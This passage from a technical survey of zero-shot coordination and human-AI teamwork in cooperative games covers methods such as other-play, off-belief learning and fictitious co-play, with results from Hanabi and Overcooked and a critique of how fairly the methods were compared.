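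An optimal policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, even one that makes mistakes. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that these optimal policies are also interchangeable, so it does not matter which one a training run finds. In a common-payoff game, however, the agent can count on the 8 only if its partner does its part, and two policies that are each optimal with their own copies can do terribly together. If the corridor robots learned in self-play, each run would settle on left or right at random, so two robots from separate runs would block each other half the time.

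In that case neither robot has made a mistake. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. Even an expert human would lose points with them by taking "red" to mean only red. Self-play agents may also fail with strangers because of poor state coverage, meaning that they rarely met the situations strangers create.

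### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If the reward is 1 for every lever, the players can do no better than choose at random, and they match one time in ten.

Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9. The other nine are indistinguishable, so players who choose among them at random match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both players instead choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, they earn 0.9 every time.

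Agents trained through self-play never learn this solution. An agent that plays with its own copy can earn the full reward of 1 by settling on any of the nine better levers, so nothing in training pushes it towards the 0.9 lever. Over 30 runs, the self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed completely with agents from other runs.

Freezing the partners would not help here. Treutlein and colleagues consider an ad hoc agent trained as a best response to a population of self-play agents. Those partners are spread over the nine better levers, so the agent also chooses one of the nine and earns about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever would earn nothing because none of these partners choose it. It is a good choice only if the partner has also been designed to work with strangers, which zero-shot coordination assumes and ad hoc teamwork does not.

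### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, prevents the agent from relying on choices that a stranger could just as well have made differently. It requires a list of the game's symmetries. A symmetry, $\phi$, is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leaves all the probabilities and rewards unchanged. For example, swapping two levers that each give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever isn't, because the rewards change. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 symmetries.

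A symmetry can also relabel a policy. If $\pi$ is "pull lever 3" and $\phi$ swaps levers 3 and 7, then $\phi(\pi)$ is "pull lever 7". Write $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ for the two players' parts of a joint policy, $J$ for the pair's expected total reward and $\Phi$ for the set of symmetries. The two training objectives are then

$$\text{self-play:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi^1, \pi^2), \qquad\qquad \text{other-play:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\,[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))].$$

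Self-play rewards the agent for doing well with its partner unchanged, while other-play first shuffles the partner's labels using a symmetry of the game chosen uniformly at random.

Hu and colleagues show that this is the same as having both players shuffle their labels independently:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2))) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

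The first step applies another relabelling, $\phi_1$, to both players. This doesn't change the score, because a symmetry leaves the game unchanged. The second step holds because a uniformly random relabelling followed by a fixed one is still uniformly random. In the final expression, each player draws and plays its own relabelled version of the policy, so other-play scores a policy as a uniform mixture over its relabelled versions.

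In the lever game, other-play selects "pull the 0.9 lever" because that policy stays the same under every symmetry and scores 0.9, while "pull lever 3" turns into a random choice among nine levers and scores 1/9. The mixture also fairly describes the designers' situation. If two designers train agents separately and cannot agree on labels, neither can control which version of a policy the other's agent will learn.

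The training procedure needs only a small change to self-play. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent and applies it to everything the agent sees and does, so one Hanabi player's red cards may be the other player's blue ones. The agents then learn from the shared reward as usual. The partner is still a learning copy, not a frozen agent, but the two can no longer agree on a secret meaning for "red".

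In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi. They added it to a leading self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder, and trained 12 agents for each variant, using four network designs.

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
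| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Adding the task of predicting whether a card was playable, discardable or neither improved cross-play scores slightly more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that this task encourages agents to act on facts about the cards. Agents' scores with their own copies hardly differ, so someone looking only at those scores would have missed the failure with strangers.

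They also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. With the other-play agent, teams scored 15.75 on average and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Contrary to the usual rule, teams kept their points when they lost all their lives. In the 20 comparisons on the same deck of cards, the other-play agent did better in 15, tied in 2 and did worse in 3.

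The self-play agent in this test did badly with people, even though it had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. The trial was small and covered one game. Its scores also don't measure whether people enjoy the partnership, a limitation that later complaints about some trained Hanabi agents showed.

### Ties that relabelling cannot break

Relabelling the colours removes only conventions that depend on particular colours. Hu and colleagues found that one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is as arbitrary as one about red, but relabelling the colours doesn't remove it.

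Treutlein and colleagues showed that the difficulty goes deeper than a poor choice of symmetries. Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Without shared labels, they have to choose at random in round one. If they happen to match, they have something to build on, and there are two equally good ways to use it:

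- Both repeat the lever they have just pulled.
- Both switch to the other lever.

If they did not match, they choose at random again. Whether both players plan to repeat or to switch after a match, they earn 0.5 on average, since half the pairs match in the first round and can then be sure of 1 in the second. Both plans maximise the other-play objective. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every pair that matched in round one fails in round two, and the average falls to −0.5. In the experiments, other-play learned both plans about equally often. The original argument that other-play was optimal assumed that its objective had only one maximum, or that all its maxima were compatible.

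Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw may explain part of the gap between the Hanabi scores of 23.93 and 15.32. If so, better optimisation would not have closed the gap.

Treutlein and colleagues proposed breaking ties in a way that all the designers agree on. Each designer trains many policies with other-play, gives each policy a number and keeps the one with the highest number. The numbers come from a neural network with random weights, which every designer generates from the same seed. The network evaluates records of play after a step that removes the labels, so equivalent policies get the same number. With 32 policies to choose from, separately trained agents came close to the best possible cross-play score. They also proved that other-play with consistent tie-breaking is optimal for the problem as they formalised it.

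They nevertheless reject this tie-break as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because designers who can agree on a random network can also agree on an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination is meant to work without one. A tie-break based on a natural preference for simple behaviour would be easier to defend, and might favour repeating over switching. Even this would not help in another of their games, where every policy that is optimal under other-play requires one particular player to give way after a mismatch. It would be more sensible for both players to choose again at random, but that scores lower under other-play.

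Treutlein and colleagues propose letting designers share general ideas about a learning method, but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. This vagueness may also be a practical problem for the usual cross-play tests, because all the agents come from one team's code and may share unintended habits.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents cooperate less well when they are trained with different versions of the same method, other-play. They built 22 versions that differed in details such as the network's memory, its initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each to play Yokai, a cooperative card game. Eleven versions produced agents that played too poorly to be useful. Agents from the other eleven averaged 4.89 with partners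 from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within chance. But one team wrote every version, so the experiment could not show what happens when two teams interpret the same description differently. It also covered only one game and one method.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach that does not require a list of symmetries. It starts from the difference between the facts a move reveals and what only someone who knows the convention can infer from it. If a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the card is green, whoever gave the hint. But to conclude that the card is also safe to play, the other player has to know how their partner chooses hints.

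Off-belief learning trains an agent to ignore the second kind of information about the past while still planning for a competent partner in the future. It uses two policies. The first, $\pi_0$, is fixed in advance and usually chooses at random. The second, $\pi_1$, is the one to be learned. At each turn, the agent interprets all earlier moves as if $\pi_0$ had made them, and expects $\pi_1$ to make all later ones. If $h$ is everything a player has seen and done so far, the value of its situation is

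$$V(h) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid h, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the full histories, hidden cards included, that fit what the player has seen. The formula weights each history by how likely it would be if everyone had been playing $\pi_0$, and values it as if everyone will play $\pi_1$ from then on.

A random player is equally likely to give any hint, so the agent learns the colour of the hinted card but nothing about the player's intentions. The agent still has good reason to give useful hints itself, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts.

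An agent trained as a simple best response to a random partner would not learn this. Hu and colleagues show the difference with a game in which Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light with no penalty, remove the barrier for a penalty of 5 so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1.

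In one game, Alice sees a pet behind a barrier and Bob must guess whether it is a cat or a dog. Agents trained in self-play use a light as a code. The light means "cat" in half of the training runs and "dog" in the other half, so pairs from separate runs earn 10 or lose 10 about equally often. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner ends the game and takes 1, because showing the pet doesn't help a partner who guesses at random. Off-belief learning finds the solution that any stranger would understand, in which Alice gives up some reward to remove the barrier, Bob looks, and they earn 5 overall.

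For a given $\pi_0$, the method has exactly one solution in turn-based games because it can work backwards from the last move. The value of that move depends only on the facts and on $\pi_0$, the value of the move before it depends on the last move, and so on to the start. In ordinary self-play, the meaning of an early hint depends on how the partner will read it, and the partner's reading depends on the situations in which the agent gives the hint. This circularity lets different runs settle on different codes. The method's learning rule also gives equally good actions equal probability, so it doesn't break ties arbitrarily.

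Hanabi is too large for exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to guess a player's own cards as if $\pi_0$ had made every move so far. At each turn, the program draws a possible hand from these guesses, simulates the next moves with that hand and learns from the simulated result.

The process can then be repeated with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent interprets moves as if a sensible level-1 player had made them. If its partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent can infer that the partner knows something. Conventions return this way, but each one develops from the level below rather than from an accident of training.

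| Agent in two-player Hanabi | With own copy | In cross-play | With a rank-hinting agent | With a colour-hinting agent | With a human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 result shows that a pair can score almost 21 out of 25 without any conventions. This agent knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it played. By level 4, the agents scored as well as other-play agents when paired with their own copies, and better in cross-play.

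The columns for unfamiliar partners are more informative. Other-play agents in this experiment consistently learned to signal with ranks, and the rank-hinting partner was one of them. With a partner that signalled with colours, their average fell to 4.05. Other-play had produced a convention that its own agents shared, which was enough for a high cross-play score but of little use with other partners. The level-4 agent performed much more evenly with the two partners. It also scored almost twice as much as other-play with the human proxy, though that is only indirect evidence about people.

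Off-belief learning has trouble when players move simultaneously. In a single round of the lever game there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues address this by pretending that one player moves first in secret, but their choice of order can change the resulting policy.

### Learning without a list of symmetries

Other-play requires someone to specify the task's symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but hard for a messy task. Two recent methods try to keep other-play's basic idea without this requirement.

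*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) looks for transformations that turn a good policy into an equally good one, even when the rules of the game are not symmetrical. For example, one route might give a reward of 1 immediately and another give the same reward a step later. Swapping the routes changes the game, so it is not a symmetry in the original sense. But if only the total reward matters, agents from separate training runs may learn different routes and then fail to coordinate when paired.

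To find such transformations, each designer first trains a few self-play policies and freezes them. The designer's program then swaps two actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score well after the swap. It repeats this for many swaps, keeps the transformations that best preserve the score, and uses them for other-play.

In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 learned transformations averaged 21.64 points in cross-play. Ordinary other-play agents, which used all 120 colour symmetries, averaged 8.61, and plain self-play agents averaged 4.02. Ordinary other-play scored much lower here than in the earlier tables, probably in part because the base learning algorithm differed from the one Hu and colleagues used.

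In OvercookedV2, a version of the cooking game in which the cooks have different information, the method raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with an agent's own copy dropped from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents became much worse at cooking. The method still fails in the two-lever game, where no relabelling turns repeating into switching.

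Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Many training programs give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, so that they keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. This works even if nobody knows what those symmetries are. After training, the agent drops the randomness and always takes its most probable action.

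In one example game, two players each choose among three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, but lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third, they earn 1. Agents trained with copies of themselves settle on the first or second action. When a bonus makes the partner act almost randomly, the first two actions each earn about 0.33 points on average and the third earns 1, so the agent learns to choose the third.

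In Hanabi, an ordinary learning algorithm with a large bonus achieved higher cross-play scores than all earlier specialised methods. However, the policy that all runs agree on can be a bad one, as Forkel and colleagues found in Yokai and in a small constructed game. The lever game has the same problem. If a partner pulls all ten levers about equally often, choosing a 1-point lever earns about 0.1 points on average, while choosing the 0.9-point lever earns only about 0.09. The bonus therefore steers the agent away from the only lever that two strangers could agree on.

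### Agreeing during the game

In some tasks no option stands out, and the players can only agree on one while they play. People in this situation look at the thing they have in mind and notice where the other person is looking. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues imitate this behavior in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026).

Their method, MATE, adds three elements to the training:

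- Other-play relabels each agent's view, so that "always take the green card" cannot become a rule.
- Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network was directing its attention one step earlier, translated into its own labels.
- An extra training signal rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. Because it counts only relevant objects, the agents cannot agree to stare at an empty corner.

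In the simplest test, agents have seven steps to point at any of five cards. Each then privately picks a card, and they succeed if they pick the same one. Self-play agents always succeeded with their own copies but did no better than chance with others. Other-play agents did no better than chance with either. MATE agents succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time with their own copies and 82.3 per cent with others.

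The comparison with other-play is slightly uneven because the other-play agents received no information about what their partner was doing, and no method could have done better than chance under those conditions. It is more useful to compare MATE with versions that lacked one element. Agents that saw each other's attention but had no training signal tied to objects performed at chance. Agents trained without other-play succeeded every time with their copies but performed at chance with strangers, so they had turned attention into another private code.

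MATE also helped in harder games. In a foraging task where agents had to collect each apple together, it scored 0.446 in cross-play, against 0.229 for self-play. In OvercookedV2 it scored 132.2, against 116.8 for other-play and 125.3 for the large randomness bonus, though its lead over the randomness bonus is too small to rely on, given the spread between runs. The cooks could see a common part of the kitchen in only about 262 of 400 steps, which limited how much shared attention could help.

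Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners. A person has no attention map to transmit, so a robot would have to estimate one from the person's gaze or gestures and make its own attention visible to them.

### How a person differs from the expected partner

Most of these methods rely on the partner being trained in the same way. Choosing the 0.9 lever works very well with such a partner but is useless with a person who goes for the highest payoff. Good cross-play scores show that agents trained separately with the same method can cooperate with each other. Whether they can also cooperate with people depends on how closely human habits resemble the behavior the method produces.

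Other-play also treats labels as meaningless, even though people use them to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where two friends who have lost each other in New York should look for one another. The map has no symmetry that settles this, but people share ideas about which places are obvious. Language models can use similar ideas. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a reasoning trace in which DeepSeek V3.2 has to choose from a table with many equally good cells. It picks the middle of the diagonal on the grounds that meeting in the middle is a common human convention.

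Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, measured what an agent loses by ignoring such cues. In their game, two players can see each other's hands, and each card has a number and a letter. One player knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows one of her own as a hint. If the target is 2B and she holds a 2B, most people would show that. In cross-play, other-play agents found the target 35 per cent of the time and off-belief agents 27 to 28 per cent, while random guessing would find it 28 per cent of the time. The off-belief result is almost built into the method, because it interprets the hint as a random move.

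Ma and colleagues did better with ordinary self-play and a network that compares the features of each possible action with the features of the cards on view. With hints from ten students, agents of this kind found the target 77 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for human guessers. But these agents came from only one of two groups that emerged in training. Their group matched similar cards, as people do. The other matched cards that were as different as possible, which worked nearly as well within the group but would have confused the students. The network made the agents use similarity, but a person still had to choose the group that used it as people do.

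People also adapt to their partners during a game. In a longer version of the two-lever game, two people who found that one was repeating and the other switching would probably start coordinating within a few rounds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning does not capture this ability to adapt and invent conventions during play. Training an agent to expect a partner with the same policy gives it no particular incentive to learn how to respond when a person tries to adapt to it.

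## Does an agent need human data to work well with people?

Other-play and off-belief learning use no recordings of people. Two studies of the game Overcooked reached opposite conclusions about which training partners best prepare an agent to play with people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained their agent with a model that imitated human players. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained theirs without human data, using many artificial partners of widely varying skill, and it did better with people than an agent trained with an imitation. Much later work builds on one approach or the other, although the two were compared on less equal terms than it appears.

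### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them play in pairs. For each of the five kitchens, they kept 12 to 17 games of about 1,200 steps each. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone.

They then randomly split each kitchen's games into two groups and trained a model on each by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a player did in each recorded situation. One model, the clone, was the learner's training partner, and the other, the human proxy, was used for the tests. The learner was therefore tested with a different partner from the one it trained with, though both imitated players from the same small group.

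Because there were so few games, Carroll and colleagues gave the networks 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player, instead of the raw state of the kitchen. Some clones still got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. When they paired the models with themselves, most did about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. The models did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

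The learner then trained with the frozen clone. When the clone was its only partner from the start, the learner often failed to become a good cook and left the clone to earn the shared reward alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore started the learner in self-play and gradually replaced the copies of itself with the clone, until the clone was its only partner. This was unnecessary in the Forced Coordination layout, where neither cook can earn any reward without the other.

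In simulation, they compared this learner with self-play agents, with agents from a population of three that had trained with one another, and with the clone itself. The self-play and population agents did very well with their own kind but struggled to match even the clone, which had only learned to imitate, when paired with the human proxy. The clone-trained learner did better than both and came closer to a reference agent that had trained with the proxy itself. The reference agent's performance shows roughly how well the learner could have done with a perfect model of its partner.

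Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner, which searches for the best sequence of moves instead of learning a policy. It was practical in only two kitchens. The planner did well when it had an exact model of the proxy. When it planned for the clone but played with the proxy, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, they had made both models always take their most probable action, so a pair that returned to an earlier situation repeated itself. The clone and the proxy differed mainly in which half of the recordings each had learned from, and that small error was enough to ruin the plan. The learner coped better with the same error, perhaps because its training partner chose actions at random according to its probabilities, which led it into more varied situations.

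### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. Teams with the clone-trained learner scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between group averages with the spread of scores within groups, found a main effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise tests, the clone-trained learner outscored both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this learner outscored two people.

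These figures leave out 41 games. Some were broken recordings or games in which the person did nothing. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, and Carroll and colleagues suspected that these people were testing where the agent would break because they knew it was an AI. With the uncooperative games put back, the effect was smaller (F(2,250) = 4.10), and the lead over self-play just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06). The paper gives p < .01 for this overall effect too, but that F corresponds to about .018. There is a fair case for excluding such games from a test of cooperation, but people who get a new assistant probably behave this way quite often.

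The clone-trained learner's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out how to handle the other agents, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even if its partner was standing there, and people learned to keep out of the way.

They also describe how the agents behaved, though as impressions and not as measurements:

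- In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the upper of the two pots. People used both, so an agent might stand waiting for soup from the upper pot while its partner filled the lower one. The clone-trained learner used whichever pot suited the situation.
- In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to go the same way round, and kept bumping into a person until the person gave way. The clone-trained learner could lead or follow. With a plate in hand, it insisted on the shorter route to the pot, but with an onion it tended to go whichever way the person had chosen.
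- In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, training went less well, and the learner let the human model do most of the hard work.

The learner could not make use of people's ability to adapt, because the clone never adapted. Training did not reward the learner for being easy to learn from or for relying on its partner to improve.

Carroll and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from modelling people. They had some direct evidence, since the clone predicted what the 60 people did fairly well, while the self-play agents predicted it poorly. But a clone also acts more randomly than a trained self-play agent, so they considered that the learner might have benefited from covering a wider range of states, whether or not the clone resembled a person.

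Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also have made agents more robust but had not. However, their population had only three members, and Strouse and colleagues later suggested that such a small group may have lost its variety. Carroll and colleagues did accept that training over a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

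### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues' method, fictitious co-play, widens the range of partners and uses no human data in training. This avoids the cost and possible privacy problems of recording people, which also arise when developers build user simulators from real conversations. The method has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random start. Save a checkpoint, or frozen copy, of each agent before it has learned anything, when it reaches half its final reward, and when it has finished training.
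2. Train one new agent as a best response to all 96 checkpoints, with a randomly drawn partner in each game.

Agents trained from different random starts, known as seeds, learn different conventions. In Coordination Ring, for example, the learner has to be ready for partners that walk in either direction. The checkpoints add partners with different levels of skill. An untrained partner moves at random, a half-trained one cooks slowly and makes mistakes, and a finished one is an expert. Including checkpoints requires no extra training, because every agent passes through these stages anyway.

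The partners stay frozen so that the learner has to "learn to adapt to partners, rather than expect partners to adapt to it". For comparison, Strouse and colleagues also trained a population of 32 agents together. The fictitious co-play agent has a recurrent memory, which it can use to track its current partner.

To find out what each kind of variety contributed, they removed the earlier checkpoints, added variety in the partners' network designs, or did both. The table gives average deliveries over 540 steps across the five kitchens.

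| Test partner | Full method | Without earlier checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, without earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents, which act at random | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell by more than half. Deliveries with random partners fell from 8.6 to 1.0, which is less surprising because the full pool included partners like these. Varied networks helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing.

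Strouse and colleagues also varied the number of seeds. Paired with the human proxy, the agent delivered 8.4 soups when its training pool came from 4 seeds, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. Using 128 seeds raised this only to 10.8. Four seeds with checkpoints gave only 12 partners, but an agent trained with them did much better than one trained with 32 fully trained experts (8.4 deliveries against 4.7). In this game, variety in skill seems to have helped more than variety in convention. That fits the state-coverage explanation, because beginners leave plates in the wrong place and stand in doorways, which experts rarely do.

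In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, with the agents and kitchens in random order. They earned 10 cents for every soup delivered. Because everyone played with agents from every training method, differences between people affected the results less than in the 2019 study. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred.

Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the clone-trained agent, the population-trained agent or the self-play agent (all p < .001). With people too, the agent trained without the earlier checkpoints did significantly worse (p < .001). The clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent, replicating that part of the 2019 result.

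People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, but the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = .003), though the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. Training with an imitation of people may therefore have made the agent more pleasant to work with in ways the score did not measure.

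Strouse and colleagues looked for the reasons in the recorded games. The fictitious co-play agent moved on about 35 per cent of its steps, and it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. They took this as a sign that it got stuck less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck. Movement is an indirect measure of this, because an agent that does more of the work will also move more. People moved rarely, and self-play agents would rarely have encountered such partners in training.

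In the kitchens with two pots, each player was scored on how unevenly it used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one pot. People scored 0.14. The fictitious co-play agent scored 0.11, which means it used one pot about 55.5 per cent of the time. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

### How fair was the comparison?

The clone-trained agent in Strouse and colleagues' study may have been a weaker version of the method, which casts some doubt on the comparison. It strongly favoured one pot, whereas using both pots was one of the clone-trained learner's strengths in Carroll and colleagues' study.

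The clone behind it had certainly learned from less play. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 of the same length in the 2019 study. Both studies used half the games for the clone and half for the proxy. Strouse and colleagues report having 12,000 steps per kitchen against 18,000 in 2019, but their figure appears to count each player's steps separately, while the 18,000 counts a simultaneous step by both players once. By the same count, they had about a third as much data. They report that their clones still performed comparably to the 2019 clones, well in three kitchens and poorly in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

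The number of partners differed even more. One agent trained with a single clone and the other with 96 partners, so the comparison does not separate the effect of human data from the effect of variety. A pool of many different clones would have matched the 96 partners more closely. Strouse and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches and cited evidence from *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) that training with several clones makes an agent more robust than training with one.

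Knott and colleagues doubted that average reward could settle such questions, because it hides rare failures. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific awkward cases. Each test put the agent in a situation with an obviously right response, such as taking over the work when a partner has stopped moving. None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent. Starting games from more varied states improved the test results but lowered average reward, so a researcher who looked only at reward would have rejected a change that made the agents better at handling the unexpected.

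The quality of the clone alone can decide the result. An untrained network acts almost at random, so a clone that starts from one has to learn even the basics, such as putting soup on a plate, from scarce human data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) instead started the clone from the network of a skilled self-play agent, so the human recordings only had to teach it how people differ from a skilled player. This took far less data and produced clones that could play in unfamiliar kitchens.

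In tests with simulated humans, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, while agents trained with the improved clones did best. Someone who tested only the ordinary clones could therefore have concluded that human data does harm. Yang and colleagues also argue that artificial partners will not be enough for tasks where the details of human error matter. They did not test with real people, so their results cannot show how often this is true.

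Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the most direct later comparison with people in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They recruited 80 people to play one-minute games in Counter Circuit and a harder version, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. The table gives the average reward of the human-agent teams for four of the nine kinds of agent.

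| The agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Self-play pool with an added incentive for variety | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| One clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated partners, based on the varied pool and human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Here the clone-trained agent easily beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. The fictitious co-play pool came from 8 seeds instead of 32. The smaller pool probably explains only part of the method's poor performance, because Strouse and colleagues' agent performed only slightly worse with the human proxy when they reduced the pool to 8. Liang and colleagues also trained for 100 million steps with simulated partners and 150 million with human data, while the 2021 study trained for a billion.

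In the second row, artificial partners beat a clone in one kitchen and lost to it in another. Combining both sources gave the highest averages, though its lead over the single clone in the harder kitchen could easily be due to chance (p = .43). Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent across many kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this without human data in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, and their agent outscored fictitious co-play in a test with 73 people.

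Hanabi allows a clearer test of how much human data helps, because far more recordings exist. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 of their roughly 101,000 two-player games and kept the rest private. They tested agents with human proxies based on the full collection.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
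| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Best response to a clone | About 101,000 | 22.59 |

The clone played terribly, but an agent trained with it scored 19.41. A learner can still pick up what human hints tend to mean from a poor imitation. Fictitious co-play did much worse than in Overcooked, even with 144 partners from 36 seeds. Half-trained Hanabi players probably give hints that follow no code a person would use, while half-trained Overcooked players are at least recognisable as beginners. Off-belief learning, whose agents rely less on arbitrary codes, used no human data and still did better than the best response to the small clone.

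With the full collection of recordings, the best response to a clone scored highest. Its score is somewhat inflated because the clone and the proxies learned from the same recordings. The recorded players also all followed one family of conventions, popular on a single website, so the table cannot show how well any of these agents would work with people who play differently.

### Staying close to human play

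A best response to a clone can exploit the clone's mistakes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a Hanabi clone on about 235,000 games. The clone scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, while an unrestricted best response scored 23.19 when paired with the clone. They suspected that part of this gain came from quirks of the network. The recorded games didn't train the clone to respond to strange moves, so the learner may find some that the clone happens to respond to well. The same moves may confuse a person or lead them to conclude that their partner makes no sense.

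Their remedy is to let the agent improve on human play while charging it for straying too far. At each turn, a search estimates the value $Q(h,a)$ of every action $a$ after history $h$. The agent then chooses with probability

$$P(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the clone and $\lambda$ sets how closely to follow it. With a very large $\lambda$ the agent plays like the clone, and with a very small one it simply takes the action with the highest value.

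Suppose the clone chooses a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an unusual one 10 per cent, and the search estimates a final score of 20 for the familiar move and 21 for the unusual one. With $\lambda = 5$, the agent chooses the familiar move 88 per cent of the time. This drops to 77 per cent with $\lambda = 1$ and 14 per cent with $\lambda = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 2$, the agent chooses the familiar move 85 per cent of the time if it is one point worse, but only 9 per cent if it is a blunder that is nine points worse.

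Hu and colleagues use this idea three times:

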